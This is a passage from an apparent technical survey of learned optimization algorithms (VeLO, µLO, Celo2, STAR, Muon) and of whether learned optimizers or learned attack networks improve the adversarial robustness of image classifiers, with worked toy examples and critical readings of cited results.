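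Lion, from Chen, Liang and colleagues' *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), came out of an evolutionary search over short programs. Leaving out weight decay, its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t\big)$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients and $\eta$ the learning rate. Every weight moves by the same amount at each step, as every pixel does in FGSM.

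A formula takes about as much compute to run as a hand-designed rule, and people can read it, simplify it and look for its weaknesses. But it is less flexible than a network, and its few constants, such as $\eta$, still need tuning.

### Why long runs make meta-training hard

Differentiating through training can break down even with a single weight. Take the loss $hw^2/2$, start at $w = 1$ and learn only the step size $a$. The gradient is $hw$, so every step multiplies the weight by $1 - ah$. After $T$ steps, the final loss and its derivative are

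$$M(a) = \frac{h}{2}(1-ah)^{2T}, \qquad \frac{dM}{da} = -T h^2 (1-ah)^{2T-1}$$

With $h = 10$ and $T = 10$, the best step size is $a = 0.1$, which reaches the minimum in one step. At $a = 0.15$, the weight overshoots but halves in size each step, and the meta-gradient is about 0.002. At $a = 0.3$, the weight doubles in size each step, and the meta-gradient is about $5 \times 10^8$. Both meta-gradients are positive, so gradient descent correctly lowers $a$, but no single meta-learning rate works for both. A rate that lowers $a$ by 0.01 from 0.15 would lower it by 2.7 billion from 0.3.

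In this example, training converges if $a$ is below 0.2 and diverges if $a$ is above 0.2. A deep network has many directions with different values of $h$, and these values change during training, so a learned rule can cross the boundary in some directions without warning.

The usual response is *truncation*, which cuts the run into short stretches and differentiates through only one at a time. A two-step stretch starting from $w = 1$ with $a = 0.3$ has a meta-gradient of 1,600. Andrychowicz and colleagues cut their 100-step runs into stretches of 20 steps. They also ignored the effect of the learned rule on later gradients, which avoids computing second derivatives. In the one-weight example, ignoring this effect without truncating the run lowers the meta-gradient at $a = 0.3$ to about $3.5 \times 10^7$, which is still far too large.

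Truncation has a drawback of its own, because the best rule for a short stretch can be a poor one for the whole run. Suppose two weights both start at 1, with $h = 10$ for one and $h = 0.1$ for the other.

| Step size | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0067 |
| 0.19 | 4.10 | 0.0011 |

The smaller step size removes the steep weight's large contribution to the loss at once, so it scores much better on a one-step meta-objective. With the larger step size, the steep weight swings back and forth for a while, but the shallow weight approaches its minimum almost twice as fast, which matters more over 100 steps.

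In this noiseless example, a larger step size would work better in later stretches, because the steep weight has settled by then. In real training, the randomness of each batch keeps disturbing the steep directions. Lowering the step size reduces that disturbance immediately, but the slower progress in shallow directions shows up only much later. The step size that works best over any short stretch is therefore too small for the whole run. Wu, Ren and colleagues named this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018).

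Evolution strategies avoid this bias when they score complete runs. They also cope with another difficulty. In long runs, a tiny change to $\phi$ can send training down a different path, so the final loss is a jagged function of $\phi$. Suppose that

$$M(a) = a^2 + 0.001 \sin(10^6 a)$$

The ripples are only 0.001 high, but they change the exact derivative by up to 1,000 in either direction, which hides the trend, $2a$. An evolution strategy that compares the losses at $a + 0.1$ and $a - 0.1$ recovers the trend with an error of at most 0.01. It would not prevent the explosion at $a = 0.3$ in the one-weight example, because the loss itself is enormous there.

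### VeLO and its independent test

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used evolution strategies to meta-train an optimizer on complete training runs. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (one TPU-month is a month of computation on one of Google's AI chips). They generated the training tasks at random, varying the network's type, size and activation function, as well as the dataset. They scaled each task's meta-gradient to the same length before averaging so that tasks with large losses would not dominate.

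VeLO uses two networks to compute weight updates. An LSTM with 512 units runs once for each weight tensor, which is roughly a layer. It takes as input summary statistics of the weights and gradients, the training loss, and the fraction of training completed, so it can learn a schedule. It then generates the parameters of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, that computes the update for each weight. Most of the computation is therefore done once per tensor rather than once per weight.

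The meta-objective was the final training loss. Metz and colleagues found that this gave lower losses than using the average loss over the run. As a side effect, the loss sometimes stalls or rises partway through training.

Metz and colleagues compared the learned optimizer VeLO with Adam, using a tuned learning rate for Adam, on 83 small test tasks. They measured how many steps Adam needed to match the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. Adam needed more steps on every task, more than four times as many on about half of them, and more than sixteen times as many on 14%. VeLO also usually beat NAdamW, a variant of Adam, even when NAdamW was given 1,000 tuning trials per task. However, the test tasks resembled those used for meta-training, so this was a mild test of meta-generalization.

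*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test of VeLO. It compares VeLO with five standard optimizers, run at their default settings, on four tasks from a public benchmark: classifying ImageNet photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting clicks on advertisements and predicting properties of molecules. Each task had one target for the training data and another for held-out validation data, both to be reached within a time limit.

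| Optimizer | Training targets reached (of 4) | Validation targets reached (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 2 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0 |
| SGD with momentum (two versions) | 0 | 0 |
| VeLO | 1 | 3 |

VeLO did badly at lowering the training loss, which it was meta-trained to do, but best of all at validation. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these tasks are prone to overfitting, so an optimizer that fits the training data less closely can do better on new data. They also think Adam's default schedule may have been better than the one in the original comparison. The validation results are perhaps more favorable to VeLO than the paper's overall verdict, but they don't show that it can replace tuning. On ImageNet, VeLO reached a validation accuracy of 72.9% and untuned NAdamW 71.4%, while a run that Rezk and colleagues label as tuned reached 77.5%.

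VeLO is also not entirely free of settings, because the user has to specify in advance how many steps training will take. When Rezk and colleagues gave it 75% of the true number, it reached the training target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. With the full number, the results were reversed.

A learned optimizer can also make each training step slower. On the advertising task, a step took 1.48 seconds with VeLO and 1.07 with NAdamW, an overhead of 39%. In adversarial training, this overhead would shrink to about 4% because the attack takes most of the time.

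Size is a bigger obstacle. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. *µLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) interprets VeLO's own results as showing that it has trouble with much wider and deeper networks, and with longer training runs, than those in its meta-training. According to both papers, more meta-training of the same kind is probably not a practical fix, because a task distribution that included the largest models would take too much compute.

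### Building stability into the rule

An alternative is to design the rule so that it is less likely to diverge in unfamiliar conditions. In 2022, Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analysed an update with two parts: a hand-designed step of size $\alpha$ along the gradient and a learned step $P$. On a quadratic loss with curvature matrix $H$, and under some technical assumptions, training does not diverge if

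$$-\alpha \le \lambda_{\min}(P) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda_{\max}(P) \le \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues.

With the single weight and $h = 10$, the condition holds when $\alpha + P$ is between 0 and 0.2. Without a hand-designed part, any negative $P$ moves the weight away from the minimum. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the learned part can be as low as −0.05 before that happens, but its upper limit falls from 0.2 to 0.15. The hand-designed part protects against steps in the wrong direction but makes overly long steps slightly more likely. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the loss after $t$ steps is a polynomial of degree $2t$ in the matrix that describes one step, so its derivative has degree $2t - 1$, the exponent in the one-weight example. A rule that makes training diverge therefore generally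 makes its own meta-gradients explode.

Their optimizer, STAR, applies this to a network of about 200 parameters. It adds a term based on Adam and a related momentum method, uses strong weight decay during meta-training to keep the learned part small, and divides the learned update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Harrison and colleagues meta-trained it on one task, a small classifier of clothing images, for runs of 2,000 steps. It then trained a language model with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The same optimizer network without the stabilizing changes diverged on all four of the new tasks they highlight. STAR performed comparably to tuned Adam, but only when the weight decay in meta-training was also tuned.

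A *guard* leaves the learned rule unchanged but switches to a hand-designed one when the learned rule does badly. This limits the damage, but Wang, Kirsch and colleagues point out in *Continually Adapting Optimizers Improve Meta-Generalization* that after a guard has intervened, the learned optimizer may no longer suit the rest of the run and may contribute nothing more. Their method, Meta Guard, keeps adapting the learned optimizer to the task during training, and in their experiments it did better than the alternatives they tried. However, every run now includes some meta-training, which weakens the argument that meta-training only has to be done once.

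### µLO and Celo2

Two papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 took stability further and cut the cost of meta-training enormously.

| | VeLO | µLO | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training cost | About 4,000 TPU-months | 100 GPU-hours | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| Meta-training tasks | Thousands, with many kinds of network | Simple networks of three widths on 32 × 32 images | Simple networks on four sets of 8 × 8 images |
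| Limit of the tests | Failed above 600 million parameters, according to Moudgil and colleagues | Simple networks 8,192 units wide; transformers at least 3,072 wide | Language model with 1.3 billion parameters |
| Main hand-designed rivals | Adam and NAdamW | AdamW and µAdam | AdamW; Muon on one task |

µLO deals with width. A unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, and a wider layer gives it more of them. Suppose that an update changes every weight by 0.001 and that all the inputs equal 1. A unit with 128 inputs changes by 0.128, but one with 8,192 inputs changes by 8.2, which can wreck the network. Thérien and colleagues divide the updates in hidden layers by the number of inputs, so the change no longer grows with width. They also adjust the initial weights and the scale of the output layer. Together these changes follow the *maximal update parametrization*, or µP, a set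 of scaling rules that researchers had already worked out for SGD and Adam. The new paper derives them for two learned optimizers, one of them VeLO's architecture.

Thérien and colleagues meta-trained each architecture with and without µP, on the same tasks and with the same budget, which separates the effect of these scaling rules from that of extra compute. They ranked these four optimizers and two hand-designed ones on five kinds of task, including language modelling and image classification with transformers. At the largest widths, the average ranks by training loss after 5,000 steps were as follows:

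| Optimizer | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Small learned optimizer with µP | 1.6 |
| VeLO architecture with µP | 2.0 |
| µAdam (Adam with µP) | 2.6 |
| AdamW (Adam with a different form of weight decay) | 3.8 |
| Small learned optimizer without µP | 5.2 |
| VeLO architecture without µP | 5.8 |

The optimizers with µP were meta-trained on three-layer networks in runs of 1,000 steps, but they also remained stable on 16-layer networks and in runs of 25,000 steps. The theory doesn't cover greater depth or longer training. Thérien and colleagues suspect that keeping the activations stable helps, but they aren't sure.

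The comparison with hand-designed rules is less conclusive. Thérien and colleagues tried more than 500 settings of AdamW and µAdam for each task, but only at a width of 1,024 and for runs of 1,000 steps, then used the best settings for wider networks and longer runs. AdamW's best settings are not expected to carry over to other widths, and they list the lack of an AdamW baseline tuned at every width as a limitation. µAdam is a fairer comparison because its settings are meant to carry over, and its ranks are much closer to those of the learned optimizers. All of these ranks are based on training loss, and Rezk and colleagues found that training loss can rank optimizers quite differently from validation results.

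Celo2 learns only how to distribute each update among the weights. A person sets the step size through the learning rate and its schedule, as with Adam. The learned part is a network with two hidden layers of eight units that takes each weight, its gradient and several running averages as input. Celo2 then *orthogonalizes* the update for each weight matrix, which makes it about equally strong in every direction, and rescales it to a standard size. The orthogonalization comes from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. Like Muon, Celo2 uses Adam for some parameters, such as biases.

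Part of the saving in meta-training comes from *persistent evolution strategies*. VeLO's meta-training had to finish a run before it could update the rule, whereas Moudgil and colleagues updated theirs every 50 steps and then continued the same run. Ordinary truncation would attribute the result of each 50-step stretch only to the latest perturbation of $\phi$, which causes bias because earlier perturbations helped determine where the stretch began. Persistent evolution strategies remove this bias by attributing the result to the sum of all the perturbations so far.

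Celo2 stably trained language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and reached a lower loss than AdamW. On ImageNet it reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps. On three Atari games it matched AdamW, while VeLO stalled at much lower scores. Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long as Adam because of the orthogonalization, and needs more memory.

Celo2's parameters came from tiny image tasks, but Moudgil and colleagues chose parts of its design by comparing how well different versions trained the 30-million-parameter language model. These choices made a large difference. Using four units per layer instead of eight raised the loss from 3.81 to 4.13, and leaving out *task augmentation*, which randomly rescales the weights of the practice networks, raised it to 4.42. The 4.5 GPU-hours cover only the meta-training of one version.

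One of these choices also complicates the comparison with AdamW. Both optimizers keep a running average of squared gradients, with a constant that controls how quickly older gradients lose weight. Moudgil and colleagues tried four values for Celo2 and chose 0.95, which they describe as standard for recent language models. Celo2's loss was 3.81 with 0.95 and 3.89 with 0.999. But they list 0.999 for AdamW. They took many of AdamW's settings from earlier work with a larger tuning budget, so 0.999 may have been a good choice, but running AdamW with 0.95 as well would have shown whether it was.

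The comparison with Muon, on the 124-million-parameter model, better isolates what the learned part of Celo2 contributes. One version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of the learned network instead of a running average of gradients. Its final loss was 3.3559 and Muon's was 3.3564, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. The default version of Celo2 finished slightly behind, at 3.3679. The learning rates listed for Muon jump from 0.01, which worked best, to 0.215, so unless this is a misprint, Muon might have done better with a rate in between. Even taken at face value, the results suggest that much of Celo2's advantage over AdamW comes from orthogonalization, the hand-designed step it borrowed. All of these figures come from Celo2's developers, and VeLO's advantage over Adam in training also looked large until Rezk and colleagues tested it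 on other tasks.

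## Learned weight optimizers that aim at robustness

VeLO, µLO and Celo2 were meta-trained to lower the loss on clean data. If meta-training rewarded robustness instead, an optimizer might learn to find robust solutions and produce a robust model from clean images alone, without a compute-intensive attack in the training loop.

A learned optimizer can improve robustness only if many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well and different optimizers reach different sets. Meta-training must also be able to find an optimizer that reaches the robust ones.

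### How an update rule can favor robust weights

A linear model with two inputs can meet all of these conditions. It predicts a number, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. In the training data the first input is always twice the second, and the target is five times the second. Any weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ fit perfectly, so the data cannot decide between (2, 1) and (2.5, 0). If both weights start at zero, the update rule decides. Suppose the rule keeps the sign of each gradient component $g_i$ but raises its size to a power $\phi$:

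$$\Delta w_i = -\eta \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\, |g_i|^{\phi}$$

This is gradient descent when $\phi = 1$ and *sign descent* when $\phi = 0$. Sign descent is a simplified form of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount. The first gradient component is always twice the second, so the weights move along the direction $(2^\phi, 1)$ until they fit the data.

| $\phi$ | Final weights | Largest change an attack can cause, per unit of budget | Typical change from random noise, per unit of standard deviation |
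|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.67, 1.67) | 3.33 | 2.36 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 2 | (2.22, 0.56) | 2.78 | 2.29 |
| Very large | (2.5, 0) | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The clean loss is zero in every row, so a meta-objective based on clean data would have the same value for all of these rules. If the meta-objective added random noise to the inputs, meta-training would select $\phi = 1$, but if it used an attack that can change each input by up to $\epsilon$, meta-training would make $\phi$ as large as possible.

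The choice of optimizer also affects the robustness of real networks. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained networks on clean data from seven datasets with SGD and two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp. They tried a wide range of learning rates and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. Clean accuracy hardly depended on the optimizer, but the SGD models were consistently more accurate under random noise and two kinds of attack. Averaged over these three perturbations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.2% with SGD, 57.7% with Adam and 56.5% with RMSProp, and on CIFAR-100 it was 55.7%, 45.3% and 47.6%. Ma and colleagues chose the perturbation sizes separately for each dataset, so these averages are not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

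They trace the difference to parts of the image that the classifier doesn't need. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images, either the highest frequencies or the weakest components, barely changed accuracy on the original test images. Training on clean images therefore does little to constrain how a network responds to those components. Noise in the lowest frequencies hurt all the models about equally, but noise in higher frequencies did more damage to those trained with Adam and RMSProp.

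Ma and colleagues then analysed a linear model with three frequencies, one of them absent from the data. Gradient descent leaves the weight for the absent frequency at its starting value. Sign descent changes it, because taking the sign of the gradient pixel by pixel introduces frequencies that the gradient did not contain. In a simulation, both rules fitted the data almost perfectly, but the loss under attack was about 15% higher with sign descent. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) had already described a problem in which SGD finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods. The adaptive solution also generalizes worse there, so the example does not separate robustness from ordinary accuracy.

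Robust and fragile solutions probably don't fit the data equally well at the perturbation budgets used in adversarial training. Training against PGD lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about 8 points. Later models have narrowed this gap, but an optimizer designed for robustness may still have to fit clean data less well, which it could do through strong weight decay, for example. However, clean gradients don't show which features an attacker can change, so the optimizer would have to learn this during meta-training.

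### Meta-training for robustness to noise

In their 2019 work on input noise, Metz and colleagues tested whether meta-training can produce such a preference. Their optimizer is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, applied to each weight separately. Its inputs include the weight, its gradient, running averages of the gradient over five time scales, and the number of steps taken. It outputs a direction and the logarithm of a step length. Because it receives the weight and the step number, it can learn its own forms of weight decay and learning-rate schedule.

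The optimizer trained a four-layer convolutional network on clean CIFAR-10 images. The meta-objective was the network's loss on validation images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Meta-training used truncated evolution strategies, with stretches that grew from 100 to 10,000 steps. Some attempts did not converge, so Metz and colleagues kept the best of three random seeds.

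At a noise level of 0.05, a network trained on clean images with the learned optimizer had a lower test loss than one trained using Adam with a tuned learning rate, even when Adam's training images had the same level of noise. Above a noise level of about 0.08, training with Adam on noisy images gave a lower loss than training with the learned optimizer on clean ones. Combining the learned optimizer with noisy training images gave the lowest losses. Metz and colleagues plotted losses and gave no accuracies, so the practical size of the learned optimizer's gain is unclear.

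Adam had no learning-rate schedule or regularization, whereas the learned optimizer could learn both. This difference, rather than the noisy meta-objective, may explain the learned optimizer's advantage. A second learned optimizer, meta-trained on clean validation images, would have separated the two explanations, but Metz and colleagues included one only in their next experiment.

That experiment used nine common image corruptions, with seven in the meta-objective and two, frosted-glass blur and fog, held out. Metz and colleagues tracked results on only four of the nine to save computation. When the training images were clean, the optimizer meta-trained on corruptions beat both Adam and the second learned optimizer on shot noise and on the held-out frosted-glass blur, but it lost to the second learned optimizer on brightness. The paper gives conflicting accounts of fog, but its summary claims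 an improvement on only half of the held-out corruptions, which suggests that the optimizer lost on fog too.

Training on corrupted images helped far more than changing the optimizer. It greatly improved results with Adam and with both learned optimizers, including on corruptions absent from the training images.

None of this shows robustness to attacks, because random noise is much weaker, and a network that is accurate under such noise could still fail under PGD. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, an attack with a budget of 8/255 could move the score by about 9.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 typically moves it by only about 0.28 if all the weights are the same size.

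### Meta-training with adversarial examples

In *Learning to Learn from Mistakes*, Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) meta-trained an optimizer by having it train networks on adversarial examples made with FGSM or PGD. The optimizer is an LSTM of the same size as the one built by Andrychowicz and colleagues. Serban and colleagues then used it to train new networks, reportedly on clean images only, and measured their loss on attacked images.

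For handwritten digits, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units for 100 steps, with budgets from 0.05 to 0.3. They used half of the training images for meta-training and the other half for testing. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small convolutional network for 1,000 steps, using separate LSTM parameters for its convolutional and fully connected layers. Under FGSM, the learned optimizer's loss was similar to Adam's and sometimes lower. Under PGD, the difference was smaller on digits. On CIFAR-10, both optimizers reduced the PGD loss only slightly, though the learned one did better.

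The significance of this result depends on whether Adam trained on adversarial examples, which the paper does not make clear. Matching Adam without adversarial examples would be impressive if Adam used them, but no achievement if Adam used only clean images, because its networks should then have had almost no robustness. The paper is also inconsistent about the learned optimizer's training data. It repeatedly describes training the new networks on clean images, but the settings listed for digits give the clean loss a weight of zero, and a figure caption mentions both clean and adversarial data. If the learned optimizer did use adversarial examples, the experiment did not test whether clean data is enough for robustness.

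Serban and colleagues also tried an LSTM meta-trained only on clean examples, and it did much worse. This suggests that meta-training on adversarial examples had changed what the optimizer learned. But by their description, this LSTM had to train networks on adversarial examples, so it may have done worse simply because the gradients differed from those in its meta-training.

The results are loss curves, and a lower loss on attacked images does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. Suppose one model gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% on every attacked image. Its loss is 2.3 and its accuracy is about 10%. A second model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on half of the images and 0.1% on the rest. Its average loss is higher, at 3.5, but so is its accuracy, at 50%.

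The runs were also very short. Each used 100 steps of 128 images, or 12,800 images in total, which is less than half of one pass through the data reserved for the test. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 often takes around 100 passes. Serban and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results, so the lower losses might partly reflect gradient masking. They also concede that optimizers like theirs don't transfer to other activation functions or to clearly different architectures, which limits how widely a meta-trained optimizer can be reused.

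### Hand-designed optimizers in adversarial training

A learned update rule could still be useful if training keeps the attack and changes only the outer minimization. Studies of hand-designed rules suggest how large the gain could be. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, replacing SGD with Adam lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.5 points. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to Muon, the source of Celo2's orthogonalization step.

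They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes through the data, using ten steps of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD found in AutoAttack. Three were convolutional networks and two were vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches. With a budget of 8/255, the best saved version of each model had the following clean and robust accuracies:

| Network | SGD (clean / robust, %) | AdamW (clean / robust, %) | Muon (clean / robust, %) |
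|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 78.6 / 45.8 | 65.2 / 39.6 | 78.0 / 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.0 / 44.1 | 69.9 / 42.5 | 83.2 / 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 76.0 / 41.1 | 73.4 / 42.6 | 82.1 / 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 64.7 / 31.0 | 17.9 / 12.1 | 60.7 / 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 70.2 / 34.3 | 17.0 / 12.9 | 60.4 / 31.8 |

Training with Muon made every network more robust than training with AdamW did, and it made the two wide convolutional networks more robust than SGD did. Muon needs more computation, but training the WideResNet-34-20 took only 1.4% longer than with SGD. Yan and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against two kinds of attack. The ResNet-50's robust accuracy against the attack that limits the change to each pixel was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. They think Muon needs more tuning at that scale.

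The lead over SGD on the wide networks is less convincing than it looks because SGD did unusually badly. Jia and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-34-10 with plain PGD training and reached 51.7% under AutoAttack, 7.6 points above Yan and colleagues' SGD result and 5 above their Muon result. SGD's robust accuracy also fell as the convolutional networks grew, although larger networks are usually more robust. Yan and colleagues list a learning rate of 1.0 for convolutional networks, ten times the value in Pang and colleagues' baseline, and describe no separate tuning for each optimizer on these networks. AdamW probably underperformed too. On a similar ResNet-18, Pang and colleagues reached 83.2% clean accuracy with Adam, compared with Yan and colleagues' 65.2% with AdamW.

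The choice of attack is a smaller concern. The paper gives separate AutoAttack results for the WideResNet-34-10, but they match the main results to two decimal places, so both tables probably report the same evaluation. The three optimizers also ranked in the same order on that network under 100 steps of PGD.

An optimizer's advantage can also depend on when training stops. Yan and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 against two kinds of attack and measured the share of images it classified correctly under every kind they tested. After 10 to 15 passes through the training data, this share was about 40% or more with Muon and 25% to 35% with SGD. But the best saved SGD model finished slightly ahead, with 40.4% against 39.3%, so a meta-objective that scored only early training would have led to the wrong choice. In other runs, Muon lost robustness late in training. On ViT-B, its robust accuracy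 dropped from 30.4% to 19.9%, while SGD's dropped from 31.0% to 26.2%.

Yan and colleagues compared Muon with another hand-designed rule, *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), which favors weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. On the WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy with SAM was 46.1% for the best saved model and 46.2% at the end of training, while with Muon it fell from 46.7% to 43.8%. SAM needs a second backward pass and took 12% longer in one comparison.

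### Why Muon might help

Yan and colleagues' explanation concerns the *spectral norm* of a weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. If no layer stretches its input much, a small perturbation can't grow much on its way through the network. Orthogonalization gives each Muon update a spectral norm of about 1. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, the norm of a weight matrix $W$ after one step therefore satisfies

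$$\lVert W_{t+1} \rVert_2 \le (1 - \eta\lambda) \lVert W_t \rVert_2 + \eta$$

At each step, weight decay reduces the norm by $\eta\lambda \lVert W_t \rVert_2$ and the update adds at most $\eta$. These balance when the norm is $1/\lambda$, so a matrix that starts below this ceiling stays below it. With $\lambda = 0.0005$ the ceiling is 2,000, or about 2,200 allowing for orthogonalization errors. The largest norm that Yan and colleagues measured with any of the optimizers was about 55. They acknowledge that the ceiling rules out runaway growth but doesn't guarantee robustness.

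In their measurements, smaller norms did not always accompany greater robustness. AdamW had the smallest spectral norms on the PreActResNet-18 but was also the least robust there. By contrast, Ma and colleagues studied ordinary training and used a network's layers to calculate an upper bound on the whole network's sensitivity. This bound was larger for Adam and RMSProp than for SGD on all seven datasets.

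A second measure, the *condition number*, fits the robustness results better. It is the ratio of the most to the least that a matrix can stretch an input. On the PreActResNet-18, its average over the layers stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon but rose to about 50 with AdamW. This is a correlation among three optimizers on one network, and the same poor settings could have caused both AdamW's high condition number and its low robustness.

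### No recent tests of learned optimizers

There appears to be no published test of adversarial robustness for any weight optimizer meta-trained since 2022, though we could easily have missed one. Harrison and colleagues' paper on STAR, which mentions robustness in its title, is about keeping the optimizer stable on unfamiliar tasks. *Efficient Non-Parametric Optimizer Search for Diverse Tasks* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) searched for update formulas with only 128 evaluations, and one of its tasks involved models trained to be robust. In that task, the formula updates the attacker's perturbation, not the model's weights.

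A direct test would compare two learned optimizers that differ only in whether the meta-objective includes an attack. Both optimizers and a well-tuned SGD baseline would train networks on clean images, and AutoAttack would then measure the networks' robustness. Repeating the comparison with adversarial training would show whether a learned rule helps when training itself includes an attack. The clean-image version should need only modest compute, since one round of meta-training for Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours and the attack is needed only to compute the meta-objective.

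## Learned attackers inside adversarial training

In adversarial training, a learned attacker takes over the inner maximization. Its task is easier than a learned weight optimizer's because it only needs to attack the one network being trained, while a weight optimizer has to work on networks unlike those in its meta-training. An attack also lasts about ten steps, rather than the thousands needed to train a network, so researchers can differentiate through the whole attack.

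### The argument for replacing PGD

Xiong and Hsieh base their method on an argument with four parts:

1. The robustness of the trained model depends on how close the training attack comes to the worst perturbation.
2. The attack has to solve one maximization problem for each training image, and these problems are very similar. At any moment they share the same network, weights and loss, and only the image and its label differ.
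3. An attacker trained on these particular problems can therefore find higher losses than PGD, a general-purpose method, in the same number of steps.
4. Training against the learned attacker should therefore produce a more robust model.

A toy example shows how similarity between attack problems can help. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by at most 0.3, and the loss is $-(\delta - 0.25)^2$, which is highest at a change of 0.25. PGD with a step size of 0.2 uses only the sign of the gradient, so every step is 0.2 before projection. It goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.3 after projection, and then alternates between 0.1 and 0.3. A rule that moves by half the gradient reaches 0.25 in one step. The loss for another image may peak elsewhere, but if the curvature is the same, this rule still needs only one step. A learned attacker can pick up the "half the gradient" rule for this network by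 training on many images.

The advantage disappears if the loss keeps rising up to the limit of the budget, because the projection then stops PGD's fixed steps at that limit, where the loss is highest.

The first part of the argument concerns the weights. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack*, point out that a poor perturbation can move the weights in the wrong direction. They illustrate the danger with the problem

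$$\min_x \max_y \; xy$$

whose solution is (0, 0). If $x$ and $y$ both take tiny gradient steps from (1, 0), the point circles the solution and gets no closer. Suppose instead that $y$ must stay between −1 and 1 and always takes its best value. The product then equals $|x|$, and gradient descent moves $x$ straight towards zero.

An attacker that trains alongside the classifier is always slightly out of date, just as $y$ is in the first version of this example, so the two networks could keep adjusting to each other without settling. Giving the attacker the classifier's gradient should reduce this problem, because the gradient is always current.

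### Attackers that process the whole image

The idea of training a classifier against an attack network predates these papers. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) compares such a network with FGSM and concludes that learned and gradient-based attacks are different classes of attack. A model that resists one may therefore still be vulnerable to the other.

Jiang and colleagues used a convolutional network that takes a whole image and outputs a whole perturbation. Its last layer squashes each output to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by $\epsilon$, which keeps the perturbation inside the budget. They tried three versions. The "naive" attacker receives only the image. The gradient attacker also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss at that image. The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice, recomputing the gradient in between, and projects the result.

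In each case the attacker and the classifier, a WideResNet-34-10, trained together for 100 passes through CIFAR-10. The attacker's updates raised the classifier's loss and the classifier's updates lowered it.

| Attacker used in training | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | C&W (%) | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – | 1,311 |
| Naive | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | 294 |
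| Gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 53.50 | 618 |
| Two-step | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | 805 |

The naive attacker was useless for training. It doesn't receive the gradient, so it relies only on its own slowly changing weights. The classifier learned to resist its perturbations but remained defenceless against PGD. The other two attackers seem to have produced more robust models than PGD did, and to have taken about half to two thirds as long.

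The learned attackers were also strong for the amount of computation they used. The gradient attacker used a single gradient to lower the accuracy of the classifier trained alongside it to 49.68%, while 20 PGD steps lowered it only to 51.17%. The two-step attacker lowered its own classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, close to the result of 100 PGD steps. These figures support the third part of the argument, at least for the network on which the attacker trained.

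The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. On CIFAR-100, where Jiang and colleagues trained their own PGD baseline, the two-step attacker's model beat it by 7.7 points under 100 PGD steps (29.75% against 22.06%) and by 6.3 points under C&W. For CIFAR-10, they took the PGD baseline from earlier work, and a well-tuned one can be much better. Jia and colleagues' plain PGD model, with the same architecture and almost the same clean accuracy, reached 54.88% under 50 PGD steps, slightly above the two-step attacker's result under 20.

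An appendix in Jiang and colleagues' paper gives more reason for caution. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a smaller, faster attacker that compresses the image on the way through:

| Smaller attacker | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | C&W (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 85.31 | 53.02 | 42.72 |
| Two-step | 75.36 | 46.12 | 40.82 |

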